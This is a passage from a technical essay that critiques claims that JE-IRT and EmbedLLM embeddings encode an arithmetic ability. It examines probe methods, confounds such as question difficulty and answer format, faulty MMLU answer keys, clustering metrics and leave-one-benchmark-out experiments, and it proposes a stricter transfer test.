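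A practical advantage of difference of means is that it leaves fewer settings to choose. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses it as a comparison because it has no learned weights and no penalty to tune. That study turns the direction into a classifier by putting the boundary halfway between the two projected means. Yao and colleagues need no boundary because they only rank questions.

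### How difficulty enters the direction

In JE-IRT, the length of a question's embedding represents its difficulty. The alignment score divides by this length, but the formula for v does not, so a question with an embedding three times as long has three times the influence on its group's mean. Hard questions therefore count more than easy ones, and a difference in difficulty between the groups can change the direction of v.

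Suppose that all mathematics questions have embeddings of length 3 at an angle of 60 degrees, and that all reference questions have embeddings of length 1 at 0 degrees. The means are (1.5, 2.598) and (1, 0), so the difference is (0.5, 2.598), which points at 79 degrees. If we scale every embedding to length one before averaging, the difference is (−0.5, 0.866), which points at 120 degrees. The table gives the alignment scores for both directions, including those of two new questions:

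| Question | Angle | Score with original lengths | Score after scaling to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60° | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Reference | 0° | 0.189 | −0.500 |
| New question P | 30° | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| New question Q | 140° | 0.486 | 0.940 |

P ranks above Q with the original lengths and below it after scaling. The reference questions score above zero in one version, so zero is not a natural boundary. After scaling, Q scores higher than the mathematics questions because it lies further from the reference group than they do, so a high score does not always mean that a question resembles mathematics.

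To see how much of v comes from difficulty, write each mean as a length times a direction, μ_A = L_A u_A and μ_B = L_B u_B. Then

μ_A − μ_B = ½(L_A + L_B)(u_A − u_B) + ½(L_A − L_B)(u_A + u_B)

The first term reflects the difference in direction between the groups, and the second reflects the difference in length. The two terms are always at right angles to each other. In the example, the first has length 2 and points at 120 degrees, while the second has length 1.73 and points at 30 degrees. P also lies at 30 degrees, so its whole score of 0.655 comes from mathematics questions being harder than reference questions.

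If both groups pointed in exactly the same direction, the first term would vanish, but the probe would still return that shared direction, or its opposite if the mathematics questions were easier. In practice, many JE-IRT embeddings point in similar directions. Yao and colleagues report an average cosine between a question and the mean of all questions of 0.86 with ModernBERT and 0.78 with all-mpnet-base-v2. The closer the groups are in direction, the smaller the difference in length needed for the second term to dominate.

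The models' answers don't determine which lengths are correct, because the shift described earlier changes lengths but not predictions. In the example, shifting every model embedding by (2, −1.155) leaves the mathematics questions at length 3, since 2 × 0.5 − 1.155 × 0.866 = 0, and lengthens the reference questions from 1 to 3. The two groups then have equal lengths, so the unscaled direction points at 120 degrees and Q ranks above P. The shift is possible only if Q's embedding was at least 2.3 long, because the shift shortens it by that amount.

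The scaled direction does not change under this shift, which is a good reason to prefer it. Yao and colleagues scale embeddings to length one when clustering questions and comparing benchmarks, but not when fitting the arithmetic axis. Computing the axis both ways and comparing the rankings would show how much the lengths matter.

### Probing models instead of questions

A probe for an ability can also use the model embeddings, for instance by separating mathematics models from other models. The 112 models in the EmbedLLM data include about ten specialised for mathematics, such as DeepSeekMath and Llemma. Fitting such a probe is difficult because there are so few models compared with the number of embedding dimensions.

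A linear probe on 256-dimensional embeddings has 256 weights. It separates 112 models perfectly if it satisfies 112 equations of the form w · m = 1 for one group and w · m = −1 for the other. A solution always exists if the embeddings are in general position, which here means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) states the general result, Cover's function-counting theorem. If there are no more such points than dimensions, a linear boundary through the origin can produce every possible yes/no labelling, and 112 models have 2¹¹² (about 5 × 10³³) of them. A probe could separate models whose names have an even number of letters from the rest as perfectly as it separates mathematics models, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the embeddings encode mathematical ability.

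For more points than dimensions, the theorem gives the number of separable labellings of N points in d dimensions as

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 112 models, a linear boundary could produce about 94% of all labellings in 64 dimensions and exactly half in 56. In 16 dimensions the share is less than one in a trillion, so a low-dimensional version of JE-IRT is much safer to probe. Even there, a very small group of models can be easy to separate from the rest.

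Using difference of means instead of logistic regression does not avoid the problem. If all 112 model embeddings had length one and were at right angles to each other, no two models would have anything in common. We could still label any ten of them "mathematics models" and compute the difference-of-means direction. Each of the ten would have a cosine of 0.30 with it and each of the other 102 would have a cosine of −0.03, so the direction would separate the groups perfectly even though we chose them arbitrarily. Real model embeddings are not all at right angles, but Yao and colleagues found that the embeddings' variance was spread over many dimensions.

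Testing on held-out models exposes the error. In the example, a new model whose embedding is at right angles to all the others has a cosine of 0 with the direction, whichever group it belongs to. To separate training and test data completely, a researcher should also train the question embeddings without the held-out models. JE-IRT makes this possible because models can be added after training. Accuracy is a poor measure for such a small group, since a probe that labels every model "not mathematics" is right 91% of the time but has an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

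Related models should be on the same side of the split. Many of the 112 are fine-tuned or merged versions of one another, so a probe could predict a held-out model's ability from its resemblance to relatives in the training set. *ABLE* (2026) computes model vectors from how strongly each part of a question affects a model's answers, and builds a family tree from the distances between them. For a selection of models derived from Mistral, the tree matched the documented history of fine-tuning. Embeddings learned from right and wrong answers may carry less information about ancestry, but holding out whole families is a sensible precaution.

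### Control tasks

A held-out score still needs a baseline. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed fitting the same kind of probe to meaningless labels. They studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label.

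Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network did slightly better on the real task, but it could also learn almost any arbitrary labelling, so its success was weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

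The random labels have to follow a structure that the real probe could exploit. For the arithmetic axis, the obvious structure is the subject, since group A consists of entire MMLU subjects. A suitable control would pick three subjects at random, fit a direction to them, and measure how well it separates their held-out questions from other questions. Repeating this many times would show how much separation to expect for any three subjects, whether or not they share an ability.

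*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls that would suit this problem. Its probes predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning helps the model answer directly. Activations from earlier in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could rely on position. One control gives all activations from the same position a single random label. The other keeps the real labels but shuffles them among activations at the same position. All 50 probes for the main results beat the shuffled control, so they had learned more than position.

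The equivalent control for questions would shuffle labels within each subject. This would not change the labels that Yao and colleagues used, because all questions in a subject have the same label. The test requires someone to label each question by whether it needs a calculation. A probe that beats the shuffled control on those labels must distinguish calculation questions from other questions in the same subject.

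Control tasks may give misleading results. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that other evidence suggested was highly selective, yet the method scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech. A possible explanation, according to the paper, is that activations contain each word's identity, so the ability to learn random labels for words need not come from the probe itself. Question embeddings likewise contain information about subjects, which may raise control scores. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels using the vectors, which also penalises probes that rely on memorising.

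High selectivity does not show that an arithmetic probe has found the ability rather than a correlate such as digits. Random labels have no connection with digits or difficulty, so a probe that responds only to digits would also do far better on the real labels than on random ones. Barez and colleagues' claim that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property is therefore too strong for an arithmetic probe. A control task can rule out memorisation, but ruling out a correlate requires data in which the correlate and the ability do not vary together.

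### Distances between groups of models

Zhuang and colleagues checked the EmbedLLM model embeddings without fitting a direction. They labelled the 112 models with six keywords: 7B, 13B and 70B for size in billions of parameters, and coding, biomedical and physics for specialisation. For all six keywords, the average distance between two models that shared the keyword was smaller than the average distance between a model with the keyword and one without it.

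This result is unlikely to be pure chance. The distance within a random group would be the smaller one about half the time, so this would happen in all six groups about once in 64 tries if they were independent. But the six groups are not independent. The physics result also depends on a single pair, because the list of models names only two physics models. Both have seven billion parameters, so they could be close because of their size, or because both are relatively weak, and not because of physics at all.

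A similar explanation could apply to the size groups, because models of similar size often have similar overall strength. Zhuang and colleagues did not test a mathematics group, although they mention that two mathematics models should be closer to each other than to a biomedical one. They used no random groups for comparison and no held-out models. Randomly reassigning each keyword among models of the same size thousands of times would show whether specialisation brings models closer together than size alone does.

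Even a good result from that test would depend on how training happened to scale the space, because the arbitrary stretching that affects cosines in EmbedLLM also changes the distances between models. Comparing the models' predicted chances of success on a fixed set of questions would avoid this, because the stretching doesn't change those predictions.

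## The arithmetic direction and what it ranks highly

Yao and colleagues first posted their paper in September 2025. That version compared question clusters with school subjects but did not include the arithmetic axis, which they added when they revised the paper.

### Ranking the datasets

The axis is the difference-of-means direction for MMLU's elementary (378 questions), high school (270) and college (100) mathematics subjects. About half of these questions are elementary, and the rest test much more than arithmetic. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), which manually checked 5,700 of the benchmark's questions, traced most of the high school and college questions to AP and GRE exams and found that most require expert knowledge.

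Yao and colleagues then computed the alignment score of every question and ranked the datasets by their average score. Physics, economics, statistics, machine learning and algebra all ranked high. They conclude that the axis captures an overlap in arithmetic skill that subject labels don't show.

One would expect this ranking if that were true, but it would look much the same if the axis responded to mathematical wording, because physics and statistics questions are full of numbers and formulas. The high rank of algebra counts slightly against the name "arithmetic", because MMLU's algebra subject is abstract algebra, which deals with structures such as groups and rings and involves little calculation.

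The directions of whole benchmarks raise a further doubt. For each of the ten benchmarks, Yao and colleagues computed the cosine between its mean direction and the mean direction of all the others:

| Benchmark | ModernBERT | all-mpnet-base-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| MathQA (mathematics, answer options) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| MedMCQA (medicine, answer options) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| ASDiv (mathematics, written answer) | 0.41 | 0.60 |
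| GSM8K (mathematics, written answer) | 0.36 | 0.52 |

In ModernBERT's embeddings, the directions for MathQA and MedMCQA are each about 15 degrees from the rest, so they can't be much more than 30 degrees from each other. The GSM8K direction is 69 degrees from the rest, so it is at least about 50 degrees from the MathQA direction. Math word problems with answer options are therefore closer to medical exam questions than to word problems without options. Arithmetic can't be what mainly determines these directions, and answer format is an obvious candidate.

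### Comparison with the raw text encoder

To find out what training on the models' answers had added, Yao and colleagues fitted the same axis to the raw vectors from all-mpnet-base-v2. The three mathematics subjects again scored highest, but every other dataset averaged below 0.2. They attribute the raw scores to mathematical vocabulary, numbers and symbols, and attribute the JE-IRT scores to ability.

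The comparison shows that training changed the ranking, so the axis is not simply a copy of how the text encoder represents mathematics. The proposed explanation is less convincing, because if numbers and symbols drove the raw scores, statistics and physics should also have scored well above 0.2.

The sizes of the scores are also hard to compare between the two spaces. Many JE-IRT embeddings point in similar directions, so an axis that lies partly along their common direction would give nearly every question a higher score, whatever its topic. The order of the datasets is more informative than whether their scores exceed 0.2.

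Even if the order changes, ability may not be the cause, because the answers used to train the adapter also depend on difficulty and answer format. The comparison can't show which of these the adapter learned.

### The highest-ranked questions

The individual questions are better evidence than the averages. Yao and colleagues list the question with the highest alignment score in each of six subjects outside the mathematics group, and report that top-ranked questions like these consistently require some arithmetic reasoning. The table shows what a model needs to answer each one.

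| Subject | Task | Knowledge | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | Compare the sunlight reaching Mercury at its nearest and farthest points from the Sun | Intensity falls with the square of distance | (0.456/0.304)² = 2.25, or 9:4 |
| College chemistry | Find the position of the phosphate line in a spectrum when the solution's pH equals the pKa | The two forms of phosphate are equally common, and the line lies at their average | (3.42 + 5.82)/2 = 4.62 |
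| College physics | Find the next harmonic of an organ pipe closed at one end | Such a pipe produces only odd multiples of its lowest frequency | 3 × 131 = 393 Hz |
| Global facts | Say how many times Japan's GDP per person grew from 1950 to 2016 | The two GDP figures, or the growth itself | One division, or none |
| Virology | Choose the fraction that gives a disease's prevalence | Prevalence is existing cases divided by population | None |
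| Formal logic | Decide whether an argument is valid | The rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if" | None |

The first three questions require a calculation, but the calculation isn't always the hard part. One of the wrong options for the organ pipe is 262 Hz, twice the lowest frequency. A model that multiplies perfectly but doesn't know the rule about odd multiples would choose it, so success probably depends more on acoustics than on arithmetic. The chemistry question is closer to a pure test of calculation, because a model might average the two given values, and 4.62 is the only option halfway between them.

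The question about Japan contains no GDP figures. A model could recall both figures and divide, or it could have read that Japan's income per person grew by about that much. Yao and colleagues describe the question's core difficulty as arithmetic rather than background knowledge, but a model can't do the division without knowing the figures.

The logic question has no numbers. To solve it, one assumes that the premises are true and the conclusion, L ⊃ (R ⊃ P), is false, where ⊃ means "if … then". L and R must then be true and P false. The third premise then makes Q false, the second makes N true and O false, and the first makes M false. These values match the last option, so the argument is invalid. Solving the question takes several steps, which suggests that the axis may track step-by-step reasoning more than arithmetic.

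Each of these questions ranks highest in its subject, which is unsurprising in some cases. Many college physics questions involve a calculation, so a random ranking would often put one first. Calculations are rare in virology. If 3 of its 166 questions involved one, a random ranking would put one of them first less than 2% of the time. The axis therefore probably tracks something that is common in quantitative questions, though this could still be the presence of digits.

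Yao and colleagues also give the raw encoder's top questions for two subjects. The astronomy question asks how two stars look when they are too close together for the eye to separate. It contains the word "angular" twice but needs no calculation, so the JE-IRT axis's top question is clearly the better choice here. The virology question asks how many human polyomaviruses are known, with the options 100, 1, 10 and "unknown". Yao and colleagues object that this question has numerical options but doesn't test arithmetic. The same is true of the prevalence question that JE-IRT ranks first.

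### Errors in the virology questions

The prevalence question has a more basic fault. As printed, it describes a city with "a population of 250,000 cases and 400 deaths each year" and 2,500 deaths each year from all causes. The options are 400, 600, 1,000 and 2,500, each divided by 250,000.

Calculating a prevalence requires the population and the number of existing cases, but the question gives only one of them, and part of a sentence seems to be missing. The first and last options are death rates, which leaves 600 and 1,000, and neither number appears in the question. The original probably mentioned 1,000 cases, with 600 as a trap for anyone who subtracts the 400 deaths. A model can use the definition of prevalence to eliminate two options, but it can choose between the others only by guessing, inferring the missing text, or recalling the question from its training data, none of which is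 arithmetic.

Faults are unusually common in this subject. Gema and colleagues checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and found that 57 of the 100 in virology were faulty, the highest number for any subject. They estimate the error rate for the whole benchmark at 6.49%. The faults in virology were:

| Fault | Questions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer in the key | 33 |
| Unclear question | 14 |
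| No correct option | 4 |
| More than one correct option | 4 |
| Unclear options | 2 |

Many of the wrong answer keys belong to simple questions, such as one about the description of a pandemic. Gema and colleagues suspect that the errors arose when someone extracted the questions from a textbook's website. Three annotators agreed fairly well on which virology questions were faulty, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

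A wrong answer key can make weak models score higher than strong ones. If a strong model always gives the right answer to a four-option question and a weak model guesses, a wrong key would give the strong model 0% and the weak one 25%. Training would then turn the question's embedding away from models that do well in virology. Standard evaluation software uses the original keys, so the response matrix very likely contains many columns scored with wrong keys.

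Faulty questions affect the arithmetic axis itself less, since only 3, 1 and 1 of the 100 questions checked in each of the three mathematics subjects were faulty. The problem arises when researchers look for the axis in virology. If virology's calculation questions have more accurate answer keys than its factual questions, models that are good at mathematics could seem to have a special advantage on the calculations only because those are marked correctly. Using only sound questions would avoid this, but at the error rate Gema and colleagues found, only about 70 of the 166 virology questions would remain, and very few of those are likely to involve a calculation.

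### Professional law

Yao and colleagues were surprised to find that professional law consistently has high similarity to many science and mathematics datasets. Their explanation is that most law questions, like those in quantitative subjects, require multi-step reasoning, weighing evidence and drawing structured conclusions. In their example, a lawyer hires an accountant to help with a client's tax dispute, and the question is whether the accountant may testify about what the client said.

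This explanation is plausible, and the formal logic question fits it too. But if law is close to mathematics because both require reasoning, then the axis represents reasoning, and a high alignment score for a physics or virology question is no longer evidence that the question requires arithmetic.

Difficulty could also explain the similarity. After Gema and colleagues removed faulty questions, ten leading models from 2023 and 2024 scored 61–77% on professional law and 64–76% on college chemistry, but 92–100% on logical fallacies. Law was therefore about as hard for these models as at least one quantitative science.

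JE-IRT represents a question's difficulty by the length of its embedding, but hard questions can still end up with similar directions. If most models guess on both a law question and a mathematics question, training could turn both embeddings towards directions in which the models barely differ, even if the questions require no shared skill.

Another possible cause is length. The tax question has nearly 60 words before its answer options, and many mathematics word problems also describe a situation first. Models that lose track of details in longer texts would do worse on both. MMLU's European history questions would help separate the effect of length from that of reasoning, because they include a passage but involve no calculation and little formal deduction. If length is the cause, they should also be close to mathematics.

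Memorisation is a weaker candidate. Gema and colleagues found that some models matched the answer key on faulty questions in professional law and formal logic at least as often as on sound ones. They suggest that the models may have seen these questions in training. However, 11 of the 18 faulty law questions and 9 of the 13 faulty logic questions have more than one correct option, so a model can match the key on those without memorising anything.

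### A biology direction

Yao and colleagues also fitted a direction to biology. With raw text vectors, related subjects such as nutrition, anatomy and medicine ranked highest. With JE-IRT, datasets such as US foreign policy and US history moved up. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of factual recall that these subjects and biology all require.

Recall may partly explain the ranking, but it doesn't fit US history very well. The high school history questions in MMLU typically quote a historical document and ask about it, so a model can often get some of the answer from the text. Recall alone also doesn't clearly explain why the axis ranks history and foreign policy above anatomy, which requires plenty of facts too.

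The shared property could again be difficulty, except that these questions are easy. The arithmetic and biology directions might even be opposite ends of one dimension, which separates hard questions from easy ones or reasoning from recall. The cosine between the two directions would give a first indication, since a value near −1 would mean that both probes had found the same dimension with opposite signs.

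Yao and colleagues chose their explanations for law and biology after seeing the rankings, which weakens both explanations. Almost any two subjects have some broad ability in common, so "reasoning" or "recall" could explain many different results. A stronger test would have people first rate how much calculation, deduction and recall each subject requires, and only then compute the alignment scores.

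### Clusters of questions and school subjects

Yao and colleagues clustered the MMLU questions, which doesn't require choosing a group of mathematics questions. They scaled the question embeddings to length one and used k-means to sort them into 57 clusters, the same as the number of subjects in the benchmark. K-means assigns each question to the nearest of 57 centres, moves each centre to the average of its questions, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.

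They then measured how well the clusters match the subjects:

| Measure | ModernBERT | all-mpnet-base-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.346 | 0.372 |
| Inverse purity | 0.254 | 0.265 |
| Homogeneity | 0.389 | 0.418 |
| Completeness | 0.371 | 0.399 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.380 | 0.409 |

Purity is the share of questions that belong to the most common subject in their cluster. Putting all of MMLU into a single cluster would give a purity of 0.11, because professional law makes up 11% of the benchmark. Inverse purity is the share of questions that fall in the most common cluster for their subject.

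The other three measures use entropy, H, which is the uncertainty about a label, and mutual information, I, which is how much knowing one label reduces the uncertainty about another. With S for the subject and C for the cluster,

homogeneity = I(S; C)/H(S)

completeness = I(S; C)/H(C)

normalised mutual information = 2 I(S; C)/(H(S) + H(C))

Each score ranges from 0 for unrelated labels to 1 for a perfect match. Random clusters of all 14,042 MMLU questions would have a normalised mutual information of about 0.03, so values of 0.38 and 0.41 mean that the clusters match the subjects considerably, but far from completely. Yao and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 37 to 87, with ten random starts each, and the match remained moderate.

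Because homogeneity is slightly higher than completeness, and purity slightly higher than inverse purity, they also infer that the clusters are coherent while the subjects break up into several abilities. But homogeneity divided by completeness is H(C)/H(S), which depends only on the sizes of the clusters and subjects, not on which questions are in them. Homogeneity is higher here because the clusters are more equal in size than the subjects. Inverse purity also depends on size. The average cluster has 246 questions and professional law has 1,534, so law would probably be split up even if all its questions required the same ability.

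Yao and colleagues suggest that the clusters match the subject labels imperfectly because the models group questions by the abilities they require. Wrong answer keys, badly written questions or a text encoder that confuses neighbouring subjects may also scatter a subject across clusters. Clustering the raw text vectors in the same way would show whether training moved the questions towards or away from the subject labels, but the published scores cover only the trained embeddings.

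The clusters are also not clearly separate. Yao and colleagues report low silhouette scores, which means that questions are not much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. They take this as a sign that abilities overlap. It also means that k-means is dividing a fairly continuous set of points, so the clusters are poor candidates for separate skills.

Yao and colleagues illustrate how one subject can contain different abilities with two SocialIQA questions whose embeddings have a negative cosine. Both questions describe someone's behaviour and ask what that person is like, yet most models answered only one correctly. They suggest a possible trade-off between abilities, but note that the pattern is not definitive evidence. A preference for options in a certain position could be a simpler explanation, since average accuracy on this benchmark is about what guessing would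 give. If many models have the same preference, and the correct answers are in different positions, most models would get exactly one question right.

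## Testing whether the direction transfers across subjects

An alignment score describes a question, so it can't by itself show that a model has a skill. If several subjects share an arithmetic skill, models that are good at mathematics should also do especially well on calculation questions in virology or chemistry. An axis can separate calculation from recall without predicting this, because the same models may do best on both kinds of question.

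### From ranking questions to ranking models

The projection m · v measures how far a model embedding m reaches along the arithmetic axis v. To see how it affects an answer, split the question's direction into a part along the axis and a part at right angles to it. If s is the alignment score and r is a vector of length one at right angles to v, the model's ability on the question is

m · q/‖q‖ = s(m · v) + √(1 − s²)(m · r)

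For a question with s = 0.6, the weights on v and r are 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose model A has a projection of 2 on v and 1 on r, while model B has 1 on v and 2 on r. A's ability on the question is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 and B's is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, so B has the better chance, although A is further along the arithmetic axis.

If all models had the same projection on v, the axis would not affect which of them succeed, however well it sorted the questions. The projections could be nearly equal in the 256-dimensional version of JE-IRT, because part of the axis may lie in dimensions where the model embeddings have no component. Yao and colleagues report alignment scores for questions but no projections for models, so it isn't known how much the models differ along the axis.

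### The missing test

The JE-IRT paper does not test whether the axis predicts which models succeed on calculations outside mathematics. The same response matrix would allow such a test:

1. People who haven't seen the alignment scores mark which questions in non-mathematics subjects require a calculation, and discard faulty ones.
2. The researcher removes the marked questions from the response matrix and trains the embeddings on the rest.
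3. The researcher fits the axis to mathematics questions, with all embeddings scaled to length one, and computes m · v for each model.
4. The researcher checks whether m · v predicts each model's accuracy on the removed questions better than overall accuracy does alone.

Without step 2, m · v would partly record the answers it is supposed to predict.

One way to carry out step 4 is with a partial correlation. Let Y be a model's accuracy on the removed questions, P its projection on the axis, and O its overall accuracy on other questions. The correlation between Y and P after allowing for O is

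[r(Y, P) − r(Y, O) × r(P, O)] / √[(1 − r(Y, O)²)(1 − r(P, O)²)]

Even r(Y, P) = 0.80 can be weak evidence for a shared skill. If r(Y, O) = 0.85 and r(P, O) = 0.90, the partial correlation between Y and P, controlling for O, is only 0.035/0.23 = 0.15. With 112 independent models, it would have to exceed about 0.19 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The real threshold is higher because many of the models are closely related.

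If O includes mathematics questions, it already reflects some arithmetic skill, so the test may miss a real effect. Accuracy on the non-calculation questions from the same subjects is a better choice for O, since it also accounts for how much each model knows about virology or chemistry. The projection should then predict success on the calculation questions but not on the others.

The test also has to remove many questions. If a model gets about half of 100 questions right, its score has a standard error of five percentage points, and three virology questions would allow only four possible scores. Pooling several subjects would provide enough questions, but most of the calculation questions would probably come from physics and chemistry. A separate result for subjects with few calculation questions would show whether the axis applies outside the sciences.

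Even a clear success would not show that the embeddings were needed, because a model's accuracy on the three mathematics subjects might predict its success on virology calculations as well as the axis does. In that case, the result would be evidence of a shared skill, but not that the axis measures it better than a test score.

The result should also hold when the researcher retrains the embeddings from a different random start. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained IrtNet repeatedly on 3,811 models and compared the ability vectors. Even with the runs rotated to match as closely as possible, the average correlation for a dimension was only 0.10 to 0.43, depending on the number of dimensions. JE-IRT may be more stable because it leaves less freedom in its vectors than IrtNet does, but a single training run wouldn't show whether it is.

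### Predicting benchmarks left out of EmbedLLM

The closest published result for model embeddings comes from Zhuang and colleagues, who used EmbedLLM to predict how models rank on a left-out benchmark. For each of 100 random splits, they compared the predicted and actual rankings using Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models the two rankings put in the same order and how many in the opposite order.

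The agreement was significant in all 100 splits for MathQA and in 93 for GSM8K, so embeddings learned from other benchmarks carry information about which models are good at mathematics problems. But it was also significant in all 100 splits for LogiQA and MedMCQA, and in 94 to 98 for MMLU, TruthfulQA and PIQA. The method predicts medical exam results as reliably as mathematics results, so it may be measuring a model's overall strength. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) makes this explanation likely, because it finds that abilities estimated on most pairs of ten benchmarks are highly correlated across models. Zhuang and colleagues don't compare their predictions with a model's average accuracy on the other nine benchmarks.

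The counts are less informative than they look, because all 100 splits reuse the same 112 models. If the embeddings had no predictive value, about five splits in 100 would still pass at a 5% significance level. ASDiv (6) and SocialIQA (3) are close to that number, and GPQA (10) is only slightly above it. Average accuracy on SocialIQA and GPQA is close to chance, so, like ASDiv, they probably have too few real differences between models to predict. None of these failures is evidence against a shared mathematical ability.

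Zhuang and colleagues also measured how much each benchmark helps predict another. They trained one set of embeddings without the target benchmark and another without either the target or the contributing benchmark, then compared the total squared errors of the two sets of predictions.

| Benchmark added to training | Benchmark predicted | Reduction in total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | MathQA | 0.271 |
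| MathQA | ASDiv | 0.190 |
| ASDiv | MathQA | 0.103 |

They conclude that the embeddings reflect how much mathematics the models know. The GSM8K result is the most interesting of the three because the two benchmarks have different answer formats, so format alone would not explain why one helps predict the other.

The effect is modest. If the totals are sums over the 100 splits, adding GSM8K reduces the mean squared error by about 0.0027 per split. That would be enough to lower a typical error from 10 percentage points to 8.5.

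Adding a benchmark also adds training data, which could improve the embeddings whatever the benchmark's subject. MMLU, the largest benchmark, helped considerably in predicting the others. To show that GSM8K improves predictions for MathQA because both cover mathematics, one would have to add the same number of medical or logic questions instead of GSM8K and see whether the predictions improve less.

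The ASDiv result has a further weakness, because squared error falls whenever predictions move closer to the average, even if they put the models in the wrong order. Average accuracy is near 4%, so adding MathQA to the training data could reduce the error on ASDiv simply by making the predictions less erratic. This would be consistent with the near-chance ranking results that Zhuang and colleagues obtained for ASDiv with MathQA in the training data.

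### Leaving a benchmark out of JE-IRT

Yao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on individual answers. They trained JE-IRT without one benchmark, then predicted whether each model answered that benchmark's questions correctly. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result with ModernBERT first and all-mpnet-base-v2 second. The column for always predicting "wrong" is 100% minus the benchmark's average accuracy. The alignment column gives the cosine between each benchmark and the rest, as in the earlier table, but for all ten benchmarks.

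| Benchmark | Always predicting "wrong" | JE-IRT, benchmark left out | JE-IRT, benchmark included | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv | 96% | 96.3 / 94.0% | 96.9 / 96.9% | 0.41 / 0.60 |
| GPQA | 79% | 85.1 / 79.0% | 87.3 / 87.1% | 0.85 / 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 58% | 59.1 / 59.1% | 74.9 / 73.9% | 0.36 / 0.52 |
| LogiQA | 71% | 67.1 / 64.7% | 67.6 / 66.8% | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| MathQA | 67% | 66.1 / 66.3% | 68.9 / 67.3% | 0.97 / 0.96 |
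| MedMCQA | 58% | 58.0 / 54.4% | 63.2 / 63.1% | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| MMLU | 47% | 46.5 / 50.5% | 68.4 / 67.8% | 0.93 / 0.73 |
| PIQA | 22% | 26.7 / 28.8% | 80.0 / 78.7% | 0.71 / 0.17 |
| SocialIQA | 66% | 61.2 / 64.9% | 67.9 / 67.7% | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| TruthfulQA | 64% | 65.7 / 67.4% | 70.6 / 69.9% | 0.94 / 0.95 |

Even with MathQA in the training data, JE-IRT is barely more accurate on it than predicting that every answer is wrong. JE-IRT therefore had almost no advantage over that baseline to lose, so the small drop for MathQA is little evidence about mathematical ability, though Yao and colleagues take it as a sign that the other benchmarks cover MathQA's knowledge well. The same is true of the drop for ASDiv.

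The accuracy on every left-out benchmark is within seven points of what always predicting "wrong" would give. On GSM8K, JE-IRT gets exactly 59.05% with both encoders, as it would if it predicted that every model would answer every question incorrectly. PIQA has the largest drop because models answer most of its questions correctly, while JE-IRT apparently predicts that they will fail when the benchmark is left out of training.

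These results mainly reflect how poorly JE-IRT estimates the difficulty of an unfamiliar benchmark. They don't show whether it ranks the models correctly, because a method can predict "wrong" for every model-question pair and still give better models higher probabilities of a correct answer. A more useful analysis would average each model's predicted probabilities on the left-out benchmark and compare the resulting ranking with the models' actual ranking.

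### Alignment and answer format

The full table lets us check more closely whether answer format explains the low alignment of GSM8K and ASDiv, the only two of the ten benchmarks that require a written answer to every question. MMLU alone supplies about 39% of the questions, all multiple-choice, so it is unsurprising that other multiple-choice benchmarks, such as MathQA, resemble the rest.

Format can't be the whole explanation, however. PIQA offers two options per question, yet its alignment with all-mpnet-base-v2 is only 0.17, far below both written-answer benchmarks. GPQA's alignment with the same encoder is 0.61, about the same as ASDiv's. The written-answer benchmarks also don't form a clear group. In Yao and colleagues' two-dimensional plots, GSM8K forms a separate cluster and ASDiv is isolated from the other benchmarks, in different ways for the two encoders.

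Average accuracy explains some of the exceptions. PIQA has by far the highest average and ASDiv the lowest. Yao and colleagues attribute ASDiv's isolation to its 4% average, because JE-IRT learns to predict that nearly all answers to its questions are wrong. GSM8K is harder to explain this way, since MedMCQA has the same 42% average but aligns closely with the other benchmarks. Answer format remains the better explanation for GSM8K, although the wording of its questions or the need for several steps could also contribute.

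Yao and colleagues suggest that benchmarks with higher alignment tend to have smaller drops when left out. The rank correlation between alignment and drop size is about −0.4 for ModernBERT and −0.6 for all-mpnet-base-v2, which is weak evidence with only ten benchmarks. ASDiv is an exception, with low alignment and a small drop.

More importantly, a low cosine between two groups of questions doesn't imply that different models are good at them. If C is the covariance matrix of the model embeddings, the correlation between the models' projections on two directions u₁ and u₂ is

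u₁ᵀCu₂ / √[(u₁ᵀCu₁)(u₂ᵀCu₂)]

Two directions at right angles can still rank models similarly. For example, if models vary equally along (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a correlation of 0.9 between the coordinates, the cosine between the directions is 0 but the correlation between the two rankings is 0.9. This could explain how GSM8K's direction can point away from those of the other benchmarks in JE-IRT even though EmbedLLM usually predicts which models do well on GSM8K.

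The arithmetic axis should be judged by how well it ranks models on GSM8K, not by its cosine with GSM8K questions. Yao and colleagues fitted the axis to multiple-choice mathematics, whereas GSM8K requires written answers. If the axis helps predict models' success on GSM8K after accounting for their overall accuracy, that would be good evidence that it reflects more than skill at choosing between options.

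### Transfer of labelled abilities

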